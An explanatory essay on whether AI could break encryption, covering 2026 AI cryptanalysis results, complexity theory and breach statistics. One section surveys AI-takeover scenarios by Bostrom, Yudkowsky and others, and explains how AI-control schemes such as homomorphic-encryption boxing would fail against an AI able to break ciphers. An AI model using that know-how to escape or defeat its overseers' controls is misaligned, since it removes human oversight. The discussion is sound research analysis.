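In February 2023, a participant in NIST's post-quantum forum posting as Doge Protocol (2023) asked in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* whether people could train AI to break encryption. Mike Ounsworth, who worked at the security company Entrust, suggested replacing the word "AI" with "computational statistics". Ounsworth estimated that a system would need more examples than there are atoms on Earth to learn a cipher like AES-256. Daniel Apon wrote in the same thread in 2025 that "learning algorithms will not appreciably solve Learning With Errors problems". The security of ML-KEM rests on these problems, in which an attacker must find the unknowns in many linear equations whose answers are slightly wrong.

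Early experiments mostly support these doubts. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a neural network to distinguish pairs of ciphertexts produced by a small version of the cipher Speck from random data. The network was right 93% of the time after five rounds of encryption, 79% after six, 62% after seven and 51% after eight, barely better than guessing. Gohr used the network in an attack on 11 of the cipher's 22 rounds.

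In 2022, researchers at Meta and elsewhere began a series of attacks called SALSA, which trained language-model architectures on the noisy equations. The first version solved small problems in which nearly all the unknowns were zero. Later versions reached dimension 1,024 but still worked only when most of the unknowns were zero, which is not true of ML-KEM's secrets.

*MAGE* (Erickson, 2025) applied the same approach to the elliptic curve P-256. The model memorized 100,000 pairs of public and private keys but guessed new private keys with roughly chance accuracy. Training on 35 million fresh pairs did not help. The experiment was small, but there is little reason to expect a different result from a larger one.

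Neural networks learn through small corrections, each of which has to make the answer slightly better. With good cryptography, a nearly correct guess looks no better than any other wrong guess. In the earlier Diffie–Hellman example, with prime 23 and base 5, the exponents 6, 7, 8 and 9 produce 8, 17, 16 and 11, so someone who guesses 7 when the answer is 6 can't tell that the guess was close.

Google's Sophie Schmieg also argued in the forum that training a network relies on ordinary distance, while Learning With Errors is related to 2-adic distance. Two numbers are close in the 2-adic sense if a high power of two divides their difference, so 1 is much closer to 1,025 than to 2, even though the reverse is true in the ordinary sense. Schmieg thought a useful hidden link between the two kinds of distance would be extremely surprising, though not impossible.

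These points apply to systems that try to guess keys from examples. The models behind the 2026 results work differently, as the same small Diffie–Hellman example shows. Multiplying a result by 5 adds one to its exponent, even though the exponents look random. The search for the exponent behind 8 starts with a list of the results for exponents 0 to 4, which are 1, 5, 2, 10 and 4. Multiplying 8 by 15 then lowers its exponent by five, because 15 cancels five multiplications by 5 when only remainders on division by 23 count. The product is 120, which leaves a remainder of 5. That result is on the list with exponent 1, so the original exponent was 1 + 5 = 6.

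With N possible exponents, this method takes at most about 2√N steps instead of N. It is one of the square-root attacks that determine how strong elliptic-curve keys are. It requires no training examples, only an understanding of how the numbers are related. A language model can work out a method of this kind, write a program for it, test the program on small keys and revise it when it fails. Developers trained the model with the same kind of small corrections, but on mathematics, where it gets credit for partial progress.

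Ounsworth partly foresaw this in the same 2023 message, predicting that AI would speed up the discovery of better algorithms for factoring and lattice problems, but that these would have to respect the bounds in existing security proofs. Those bounds offer little reassurance, because the proofs assume that the underlying problems are hard.

Apon relied on a stronger type of proof, which shows that random lattice problems are as hard as the hardest ones. By contrast, Apon wrote, planning a route is very hard in general, but London's pubs are not laid out to make it hard. Bernstein objects on his blog that this proof doesn't cover the sizes in use. A careful attempt from 2023 could not bring the required dimension down to anywhere near 10,000, even for a simpler scheme, while the largest dimension used in ML-KEM is 1,024.

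Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare gave a better reason for doubt, and it doesn't depend on how AI works. Some problems may have no fast solution, in which case no AI will find one, but nobody can say which problems those are.

### Old tools in new combinations

Green wrote in July that AI had not yet shown the groundbreaking intuition it would need to attack symmetric ciphers. Aumasson thinks AI is unlikely to discover new classes of attack on them, because researchers have already studied these ciphers so thoroughly.

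This is a largely fair description of the summer's results. A new combination of known tools broke HAWK, and even Claude's original trick against AES only improved on an older attack.

Known techniques can still break encryption schemes, though. The attack that broke SIKE used a theorem published 25 years earlier. Finding it took someone who knew both the theorem and SIKE's published points, and few people did. A model trained on both literatures can connect them more easily. Aumasson's argument is strongest for symmetric ciphers, where specialists have already tried most combinations of known techniques.

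The history of the cipher DES gives some reason for caution. Its designers at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, while they were still developing the cipher, but kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academic cryptographers published it only around 1990, so for about fifteen years the open literature lacked what became the field's most important attack. DES itself held up well against it because the designers had prepared for it.

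By late November, Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices and OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had made the premise harder to defend. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, finds it "genuinely remarkable" that AI devised a lattice attack people had overlooked. AI has contributed to surprising new theory and produced working attacks on weakened schemes, but no single published result has done both.

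### Convincing errors and slow checking

Green's main worry in July was that models are even better at producing plausible but wrong results than correct ones. Someone then has to find the mistake, which can take longer than producing the result.

This hardly matters for an attack that can be run, because a program can check whether a recovered key is correct without human help. A model can therefore try thousands of ideas on small keys, most of them bad, and keep the one that works, and the failures waste only computing time.

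How far to trust an attack that exists only on paper, such as the one on seven-round AES, depends on who has read the argument closely. The same is true of arguments written by humans. Aumasson asked language models to look for mistakes in the security proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading conference, and the models found problems in most of the proofs, though a faulty proof doesn't make the result false. The models in CryptanalysisBench found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, one of the schemes that Bernstein had counted as unbroken.

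A scheme can also have a correct security proof and still be open to attack. Bernstein found such a gap in FrodoKEM, which is reputed to be the most conservative lattice scheme. If people sent 2^40 messages to one key of its smallest version, an attacker could decrypt one of them with a very large computation that is feasible today. The designers revised the scheme.

Slow checking hampers defenders more than attackers. A thief needs only an attack that works, and can see that it does. Standards bodies would like to act on theoretical results, years before an attack works in practice, but those results take experts weeks to confirm. AI can speed up the checking, as Saarinen showed by using it to refute a human-devised attack on HAWK, but someone still has to judge whether the test was the right one.

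Cryptographers responded in November by setting up CIRG, the panel that reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported on 29 November that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break, despite speculation online. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces much of that speculation to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that the laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli claimed, as a prank, that there was a proof of P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including factoring. After a year of real surprises, OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny the claim publicly.

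### How opinions moved in 2026

On 2 June Schneier wrote that "AI isn't advancing cryptography, but it's changing cybersecurity". Eight weeks later, on the day of the HAWK and AES results, he called them early but "definitely something to watch". His forecast about AI had changed, but the older argument that attackers seldom need to break the mathematics had not.

Green, writing the next day, expected symmetric ciphers to hold but saw plenty of room for AI to make progress against public-key schemes. Green also reported measurable improvement in the models over the previous five months and saw no sign of a ceiling. Aumasson's flat prediction, made two days later, covers all established schemes, but nearly all the reasons Aumasson gives apply only to symmetric ones.

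In 2025 the participant who had started the thread on AI in NIST's forum proposed that AI would have reached a turning point once it broke a scheme that NIST had standardized or taken to the final round of a competition. Apon and Schmieg answered with reasons to think that lattice problems were safe from learning algorithms. Seventeen months later Claude's attack ended the candidacy of HAWK, a lattice scheme in the third round. Apon and Schmieg were not exactly wrong, because HAWK doesn't use Learning With Errors and Claude didn't guess keys from examples, but they hadn't addressed whether AI could break a lattice scheme in some other way.

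The Simons Institute, a center for theoretical computer science in Berkeley, held a cryptography workshop that July. *A Decade in Cryptography Research* (lakshmic5, 2026) is an interview with its four organizers, Elette Boyle, Yuval Ishai, Abhishek Jain and Daniel Wichs. They discussed obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but nobody can tell how it works. Researchers have found weaknesses in the assumptions proposed since 2013 for obfuscation that resists quantum computers, and Ishai said "the jury's still out". At the workshop, Amit Sahai urged colleagues to look for new hardness assumptions. Ishai thought this might require cryptographers, cryptanalysts and mathematicians to work together. He was also using AI to assist with cryptanalysis for the attack on the McEliece cryptosystem that came out the next month.

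Goldwasser and Ben-Sasson both published essays on 4 December, two days after the US government's warning. Neither argues that AI cannot break encryption. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, concludes from the evidence available today that those foundations are not crumbling. Goldwasser wants laboratories to disclose dangerous findings carefully but opposes slowing the research, and hopes that AI will help establish the minimum work needed to break a system. Ben-Sasson also sees no immediate threat but warns against dismissing Anthropic's result. Because AI is very good at spotting patterns and lattices have them, Ben-Sasson wants cryptography built from hash functions to be used more widely, alongside lattices. Hash-based cryptography would work for signatures but not for key exchange.

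Both essays disclose a commercial interest. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data, a technology that generally relies on structured lattices. Ben-Sasson runs StarkWare, whose proof system relies on hash functions. A loss of confidence in lattices would probably hurt Duality and might help StarkWare, so the two founders' agreement that there is no immediate danger carries slightly more weight. But both businesses also depend on public trust in cryptography as a whole.

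## The argument that superhuman mathematicians could undermine encryption

The fullest case for concern appeared in AI Frontiers in September 2026. Pimpale argued there that AI had "a real shot" at proving every relevant public-key algorithm breakable. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody has proved that public-key encryption is secure, and it needs mathematical structure that an attacker may be able to exploit.
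2. Success is easy to check, so developers can train models on weakened ciphers and raise the difficulty as the models improve.
3. AI can put far more labor into cryptanalysis than people ever have.
4. AI has already solved problems that defeated mathematicians for decades.

Even if all four hold, the conclusion is conditional. If a fast attack exists, AI may well find it.

### What writers on AI risk have claimed

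Pimpale is unusual among writers on AI risk in relying on code-breaking. The best-known accounts of how AI could overpower humanity don't need it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists hacking among the abilities that could bring an AI to power, but by this he means exploiting security flaws in computer systems. In a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out protein folding, orders DNA from laboratories by email and builds its own nanotechnology. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs with roughly human skills could win by sheer numbers, using hacking and manipulation among other means. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes stolen model weights and superhuman hackers, but its plot doesn't depend on new mathematics for breaking ciphers.

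Some proposals for controlling AI assume that it could not break ciphers. Bostrom suggested rewarding an AI with a stream of secret numbers that serve as keys to ciphers built into its motivation system. Its operators could destroy the numbers if it tried to seize them. An AI that could compute the keys would have no reason to cooperate. In 2010 Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed on the forum LessWrong that people run an untrusted AI entirely under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. The AI could then neither read nor influence anything outside. Another LessWrong post, *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention*, presents cryptography as a defense against a single power ruling most of humanity, which could happen if one group developed general AI well before its rivals. Superhuman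 mathematicians would threaten Christiano's proposal the most, because homomorphic encryption generally relies on structured lattices.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is sometimes cited in support of this concern. In a Nobel lecture in December 2024, Hassabis conjectured that classical learning algorithms can efficiently model any pattern found in nature. Protein folding fits the conjecture because evolution produced the proteins. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Hassabis treated factoring large numbers as a likely exception, unless the numbers contain patterns that nobody has noticed. Cheng, in *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?*, reports a broader claim, with Hassabis suggesting that AI on ordinary computers might solve most problems thought to need a quantum computer, and infers that the threat to encryption has moved closer. Cheng chairs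 a company that sells quantum-safe encryption and expects such encryption to stop AI-powered attacks too, but the attack on HAWK has since made that expectation look optimistic.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

The first premise goes back at least to *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995), which described five worlds that mathematicians could not yet rule out. The worlds differ in how hard it is to solve problems whose answers are easy to check, which computer scientists call NP problems.

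| World | Which problems are hard | What cryptography is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | None: P = NP, or something close to it | Essentially none |
| Heuristica | Some, but finding a hard case takes about as long as solving it | Essentially none |
| Pessiland | Many, but nobody can produce a hard problem together with its answer | Essentially none |
| Minicrypt | Anyone can produce a hard problem and keep the answer | Symmetric ciphers, hash functions and signatures |
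| Cryptomania | Two strangers can also settle on a shared answer in public | All of these, and public-key encryption |

Impagliazzo explains the worlds through a story about the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, who answered at once when his schoolteacher told the class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. In Impagliazzo's version, the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve. To humiliate Gauss completely, Grouse must also know the answer.

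In Minicrypt, Grouse can do this with a one-way function f. Grouse picks a secret number x, writes f(x) on the board and asks for a number that produces it. Gauss can't find one, but Grouse already knows x. In Cryptomania, Grouse can also talk with a favorite pupil in front of the whole class until the two share a problem and its answer, and Gauss can't solve the problem even though he hears every word.

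This second trick needs more than a one-way function. In 1989 Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed that no general method can turn an arbitrary one-way function into a secure way for strangers to agree on a secret. Designers have to find a function with additional structure, such as a trapdoor, and that structure may also help an eavesdropper. In a 1995 paper, Impagliazzo judged the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". He counted only schemes based on factoring and discrete logarithms, and warned that no candidate would remain if both problems became easy to solve. He overlooked McEliece's scheme from 1978, and lattices have since provided another family, so public-key cryptography now has more alternatives.

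However, the lack of a security proof is poor evidence that an attack exists. Nobody has proved that AES is secure either. Mathematicians struggle to prove hardness for almost any natural problem, so the missing proofs may reflect the limits of their methods more than any weakness in the ciphers.

The premise gets its force from the difference between the last two worlds. Data can be scrambled thoroughly in many ways, and Pimpale thinks it would be very surprising if some trick could undo every one of them. But few trapdoors are known, and several have failed. Pimpale suggests that any structure clean enough for strangers to agree on a secret may also be clean enough for an eavesdropper to work it out. A list of broken schemes can't establish this conjecture. To show that the real world is Minicrypt, someone would have to break every possible method of agreeing on a secret in public. Impagliazzo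 knew of no neat description of all such methods, so he could not see how anyone would begin. Breaking the known families one at a time would be a much more ordinary achievement for an AI.

More recently, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed that a single question decides whether cryptography is possible at all, according to Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022). The question is whether computers can usually work out a string's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity quickly. This is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a time limit. If they can, we live in one of the first three worlds. If they can't, one-way functions exist and we live in either Minicrypt or Cryptomania, though the result doesn't settle which.

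Impagliazzo made two simplifications that matter a great deal for AI. He assumed that the inhabitants of each world already know every algorithm that exists there, and he ignored whether an algorithm taking n^100 steps is practical. Real attackers have to discover an algorithm and have enough computing power to run it. People may already live in Minicrypt, where secure public-key encryption is impossible, without having found the algorithms that would break the public-key systems used since 1977. AI can't change which world people live in, but it could shorten the time it takes to find such algorithms.

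### Schneier's aliens

In *Cryptography after the Aliens Land*, Schneier (2018) asked which cryptography would survive if aliens arrived with mathematics far ahead of humanity's. He thought public-key cryptography might not, because all of it depends on number theory and the aliens could know tricks that people have missed. He could not imagine them breaking symmetric ciphers, which are "so much nonlinear muddle" and very easy to strengthen.

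An extra bit of key adds less than one percent to the user's work but doubles the attacker's. Schneier proposes a version of AES with 512-bit blocks and keys and 128 rounds, and expects it to be secure "until computers are made of something other than matter". AES with a 256-bit key has 14 rounds, so the bigger cipher would take roughly nine times as long to encrypt the same data, which most devices could handle. The aliens would have to find a pattern that survives 128 rounds of scrambling, or search through 2^512 keys.

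Larger keys can't protect a public-key scheme in the same way once a fast attack exists. Schneier gives the example of Shor's quantum algorithm, where doubling the length of an RSA key makes the attacker's work only eight times greater. The owner's work in decrypting also grows about eightfold, so a longer key doesn't make attacking harder relative to decrypting.

The thought experiment has a gap, because symmetric ciphers are safe only if the aliens live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. In Algorithmica, a practical method for solving every NP problem would also recover the key of a 128-round cipher. Schneier's confidence therefore depends on the belief that our world is Minicrypt or Cryptomania, a reasonable belief that most complexity theorists share.

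If that belief were wrong, people could still use the one-time pad. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key. Every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so mathematics cannot reveal the right one. But the two sides must exchange in advance a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send, and Schneier considers the method unusable outside niche applications for this reason.

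Pimpale asks whether Schneier's aliens might already be on their way, in the form of AI. Unlike those aliens, who arrive as attackers, AI can also help the people who design ciphers. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, Green sees good reason to hope that models that can make progress against symmetric ciphers could also make those ciphers much harder to break.

### Training on weakened ciphers

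AI laboratories improve their models' mathematical and programming skills largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful behavior more likely. Pimpale argues that cryptanalysis suits this method equally well, since an attack either recovers the key or doesn't.

Practice problems would also be very easy to produce. A developer can choose a random key, encrypt some text and keep the key as the answer, as Grouse does in Minicrypt. Cryptography is possible only because people can produce hard problems whose answers they already know, and an AI laboratory can use the same ability to generate unlimited training material. The developer can then make the problems harder by adding rounds or lengthening keys.

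But training on weakened versions of a cipher may not lead to an attack on the full one. Reinforcement learning needs at least occasional success, and a model that never recovers a key gets no signal about which of its attempts came closest. Suppose each extra round multiplies the computation needed for the best attack by 64, as in the earlier example of differences passing through a cipher. A laboratory with just enough computing power to attack seven rounds would then need about 262,000 times as much to attack ten. Removing rounds also removes the cipher's protection, so a trick that works on five rounds may depend on a regularity that is gone by the eighth.

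The September factoring records show another weakness of the ladder. Coding agents set them by running a known algorithm more efficiently. More practice of that kind would make the agents better software engineers, but it might never lead them to a new way to factor.

The objection has much less force for public-key schemes, because a short key usually has the same structure as a long one. An idea that works at one size tends to work at all of them, and only the amount of computation changes. In Claude's attack on HAWK, for example, the program recovered keys for the small version, and the proof covered the large ones. A developer could even reward a model for how slowly its attack's running time grows with key length. If doubling the key length multiplies the running time by eight, as with Shor's algorithm, the scheme is in serious trouble, and tests on a series of small keys could reveal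 this before an attack on a real key was feasible. These tests might mislead, since an attack can work well on small keys and fail on larger ones. Still, they would give the model partial credit, which it could not get by guessing the key of a well-designed cipher.

Green compares working with current models to standing in a pond where the bottom drops away sharply. The model is helpful up to a certain line and suddenly no help beyond it. In July an expert could still find that line easily, but Green could feel it moving outward. This is consistent with models still improving, but it doesn't show how much better they could become.

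### More labor than people can supply

Pimpale estimates the human effort in cryptography from the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where researchers post most new work in the field. The archive received about 2,300 papers in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. Three hundred people working full-time would supply 600,000 hours a year. An AI company can run its models for many more hours than that, and the models will follow tedious leads that people would abandon.

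In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that a research version of Claude, with no human input, used 14 million tokens to find the core of a method that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The July attack on seven-round AES took about a billion tokens and cost roughly $100,000. At the same rate, 14 million tokens would cost about $1,400. This estimate excludes the cost of training the model and of any failed attempts on other problems. Even so, at such prices a laboratory can try thousands of questions that no researcher would risk spending a year on.

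Bernstein's count of broken schemes gives a rough idea of what extra labor might do. Schemes that survived the first round of NIST's contest were broken at a rate of about 6% a year. If the chance of a break depended only on the hours spent looking, ten times the effort would break about 46% in a year. The true figure would be lower, because attackers find the easy flaws first and some schemes may have no flaws. Still, a scheme's age would be weaker evidence of its security if machines could do ten years' worth of human study in one.

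Some problems may have no fast solution, as Westerbaan suggested, and more effort would not help find one. Sorting has a proven limit, since any method that compares pairs of entries needs at least about n log n steps to sort a long list of n entries. If a similar limit rules out fast factoring, an AI could not find a fast method however long it worked.

A thousand copies of one model are also not equivalent to a thousand independent researchers, because they were trained on the same papers and may share the same blind spots. Copies can still differ in practice, as when two of them disagreed about the decisive idea for attacking HAWK.

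Green doubts that adding "many new raw intelligence-hours" would do much to break symmetric ciphers. The argument is most persuasive for new public-key schemes that few people have studied.

### What AI's mathematical results show

AI's most famous results have little to do with breaking codes. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, for instance, doesn't endanger RSA, even though the hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. If a factoring method depended on the hypothesis being true, an attacker could have run it years ago without waiting for a proof. Breaking codes requires finding a fast algorithm, which is a different achievement from proving a theorem.

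The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is much closer to what an attacker needs, because it is an algorithm. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. It stated that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. In October, OpenAI announced an algorithm whose exponent is proportional to n · log log n / √log n, which falls below cn for any fixed c once n is large enough. Anthropic then released its own algorithm.

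The fraction shrinks very slowly. If the constant hidden in the formula were 1, the exponent for a problem with 2^100 variables would still be about two-thirds of n. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm needs no fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses before it beats trying every combination. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, so on any input that a computer could store, the new algorithm is an exhaustive search.

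Another reason it would be useless against AES is that writing the key search as a 3-SAT problem adds too many variables. The usual translation for AES-128 needs well over 10,000, mostly for the intermediate steps of the encryption. Trying all the keys takes 2^128 attempts, so to do better with 10,000 variables, an algorithm would need a running time below about 2^(n/78), where n is the number of variables. Fortnow (2026) makes a similar point about the traveling salesman problem in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* and other posts on the blog Computational Complexity, where translating the problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new method gives no benefit.

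The result is more troubling as evidence about expert judgment. Bill Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, had drafted a post two years earlier on why people believed three such hypotheses. One reason was that many able researchers had tried to find faster algorithms and failed, which is also the main reason for trusting RSA. All three were disproved within a month. A fourth that Gasarch followed, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

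However, the size of the improvements matters. One of the disproved hypotheses concerned finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers, which experts thought must take about n² steps. Anthropic's algorithm takes about n^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1%, before counting the new method's overhead. The experts were only slightly wrong about how long the problem takes, and a similarly small error about factoring would leave RSA secure. Public-key schemes are secure because an attacker must do vastly more work than the key's owner, and none of these results closed a gap that large.

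In matrix multiplication, AI has worked both on finding faster methods and on proving that none exist. The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and by August 2026 researchers had lowered the exponent to 2.371. OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October. According to Gasarch, the company's AI then proved in November that no method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can do better. In some attacks on ciphers, most of the time goes to solving linear equations, which is about as hard as multiplying matrices. A full test of August's attack on McEliece would have involved 2^27 equations. For that many, the new exponent lowers the number of steps from about 2^64 to 2^61, ignoring overheads, so an advance of historic size would remove about three bits of security.

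### A proof of hardness

Better mathematics can also support security by proving that a problem is hard. The clearest example is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on 23 November. It is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and Leslie Valiant posed it in the late 1970s.

The theorem compares two formulas. The determinant of a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have more terms, but the permanent still replaces every minus sign with a plus sign. This change seems to make the permanent much harder to compute. The minus signs allow terms to cancel, so a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly, while the best known methods for the permanent of an n-by-n table take around 2^n steps. Valiant conjectured that no short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've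 been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic proved a lower bound of 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, where Ω hides a constant, and that OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound.

This theorem doesn't protect any cipher. Its bound grows only slightly faster than any polynomial. With a hidden constant of 1, it guarantees only about three million operations for a table of 1,024 rows, which a phone could do in a moment. No cipher in use relies on the permanent, either. The theorem also restricts the attacker to addition and multiplication, whereas a real computer can inspect and rearrange individual bits. Fortnow warns that algebraic methods could be much weaker than ordinary computation, so a problem that is hard for them may not be hard for an ordinary computer.

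Judging by Aaronson's estimates, such results have barely moved informed opinion. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%. Fortnow doesn't expect a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, from people or machines, though he admits he didn't foresee AI finding proofs at all.

Another hardness result from the summer is closer to real cryptography. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists it among ten open problems that an OpenAI model solved. It concerns the Closest Vector Problem, the task of finding the lattice point nearest to a given position. The model proved that even an approximate answer is hard to find when the permitted error grows as a power of the dimension. Results of this type normally assume P ≠ NP and apply to the worst cases, while ML-KEM needs its randomly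 generated keys to be hard to break. Lattice cryptography also depends on looser approximations than such proofs can probably reach, since earlier theorems make it unlikely that the problem stays NP-hard once the permitted error exceeds roughly the square root of the dimension. The proof therefore makes lattice problems in general look harder, but it does not guarantee that any particular key is secure.

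Fortnow uses the name Optiland for a future in which AI provides nearly all the benefits that P = NP would bring, such as better schedules, designs and proofs, while cryptography remains secure. He wrote in November that code-breaking was becoming one of the few uses for which people would still need P = NP. Practical problems contain regularities that a learning system can exploit, whereas cipher designers try to leave none. If he is right, major progress elsewhere in mathematics could continue for years without producing a useful attack on encryption.

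### Which parts of cryptography the argument reaches

The argument applies best to structured lattices and to elliptic curves with special features, such as those that blockchain privacy tools use. Both have a lot of algebraic structure for an attacker to work with, relatively few people have studied them, and an attack on small keys is likely to carry over to large ones. AI has already found an unexpected theoretical weakness in structured lattices.

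RSA and ordinary elliptic curves need a trapdoor just as much, but they have been studied for much longer, so further research should uncover less. The unpublished weaknesses from December suggest that it can still uncover something. Unstructured lattices give an attacker less algebra to exploit, and AI's results so far have tended to strengthen the case for them. Code-based encryption such as Classic McEliece falls somewhere in between because its keys hide a structure that researchers learned to detect only this year.

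The argument is weak for symmetric ciphers and hash functions. They need no trapdoor, breaking weakened versions teaches attackers little about breaking the full ones, and designers can add rounds faster than attackers have ever learned to break them. Signatures built from hash functions share this protection. Breaking AES would probably require a kind of mathematics that no AI has yet demonstrated.

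The argument also makes a much stronger case that AI could break particular schemes than that it could end public-key encryption. One good idea can break a family of schemes, as happened to SIKE, but AI could also help invent new families.

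## Cheaper routes: software flaws, stolen keys and deceived people

Anyone with a working attack on encryption will still compare it with other ways of getting the same data. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, described the usual result: "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated."

### Shamir's law

The sentence comes from a slide in Shamir's Turing Award lecture of June 2003, transcribed on the blog Financial Cryptography (2004). It was the last of his three laws of security. The other two are that absolutely secure systems do not exist and that you have to double your spending to halve your vulnerability. According to Kabay (2004), in *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography*, Shamir's reason was that he knew of no major security failure in which hackers had got in through heavy-duty cryptanalysis.

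The idea is probably older. Threatpost's *Fully Secure Systems Don't Exist* traces the laws to a keynote some thirty years before Shamir repeated them at the RSA Conference in 2015. Its paraphrase, that cryptography "won't be broken, it will be bypassed", omits the word "typically" from Shamir's slide and so turns a tendency into a prediction.

Some of the evidence in the lecture was weak. Shamir cited Justice Department figures showing that federal investigators encountered no encryption in their 2002 wiretaps. State and local investigators encountered it in 16 of about 1,300 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence they needed. Those figures mainly show that few suspects encrypted their calls. The NSA's behavior is better evidence, because the agency probably employs more cryptographers than any other organization and could attack the mathematics if anyone could.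 Threatpost notes that the documents leaked by Edward Snowden show the agency trying to weaken standards and find ways around common encryption.

### How intruders get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, mostly from late 2024 and 2025. Excluding accidents and misuse by insiders, 31% of breaches with a known entry point began with the exploitation of a software flaw, 16% with phishing, and 13% with stolen passwords or other credentials. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story.

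Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, found much the same in over 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Software flaws were the most common way in, at 32%, followed by voice phishing at 11% and access left over from an earlier intrusion at 10% (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). These shares, too, count only cases with an identifiable entry point, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

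Verizon's 13% understates the role of stolen credentials because it counts only the first step of each breach. Passwork, which sells password-management software, says that credential abuse occurs at some stage in 39% of breaches. Kutscher describes intruders collecting session cookies, which show a website that a user has already logged in, and secret keys that programmers left in their code. An intruder who finds such a key does not have to break the cryptography that protects it.

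Attackers also change routes when one gets harder. Email phishing fell from 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2024 to 6% in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Kutscher attributes the fall to better automated filters and says attackers turned to the telephone instead. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing was the most common route into cloud services, at 23%, while software flaws accounted for only 6%.

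None of these leading routes involves breaking a cipher, which strongly supports Shamir on break-ins. But Verizon counts a breach only when someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorized party. If a state records traffic on a cable and decrypts it years later, the victim has no incident to report, so the data misses it. The data also mostly describes criminals. Money was a motive in 98% of the breaches Verizon studied in finance and 99% in healthcare, while espionage was a motive in 15% in manufacturing and 21% in education.

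Even spies, who have the most to gain from cryptanalysis, often manage without it. Kutscher describes espionage groups that take over routers and VPN devices and use the devices' built-in functions to capture passwords and other data in readable form. BRICKSTORM, a tool used in this kind of espionage, has stayed in victims' networks for nearly 400 days.

### What AI does to software

Nearly all of these incidents predate the AI models that are best at hacking. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploited flaws more on slow patching than on AI.

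Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made software flaws easier to find and exploit in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave copies of the model a program's source code and asked them to find a security flaw. The copies, isolated from the internet, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and another copy reviewed each report. They found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a working attack in the evening and had one by morning.

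The team also repeated an older experiment with flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had since fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous model, had turned the flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Hacking and cryptanalysis can be roughly compared on price. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES cost about $100,000 each and affected no system in use. The comparison slightly overstates hacking's advantage, because the old OpenBSD flaw only lets an attacker crash a machine, not read its data. However, neither mathematical result could do even that much to a real machine.

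Some of the flaws were in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. Anthropic found implementation flaws in several major ones. The most striking was in wolfSSL, a library used by billions of devices. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's program for securing important software, explains that the flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. A broken signature scheme would give an attacker the same power on many more systems. wolfSSL's developers have since patched the flaw.

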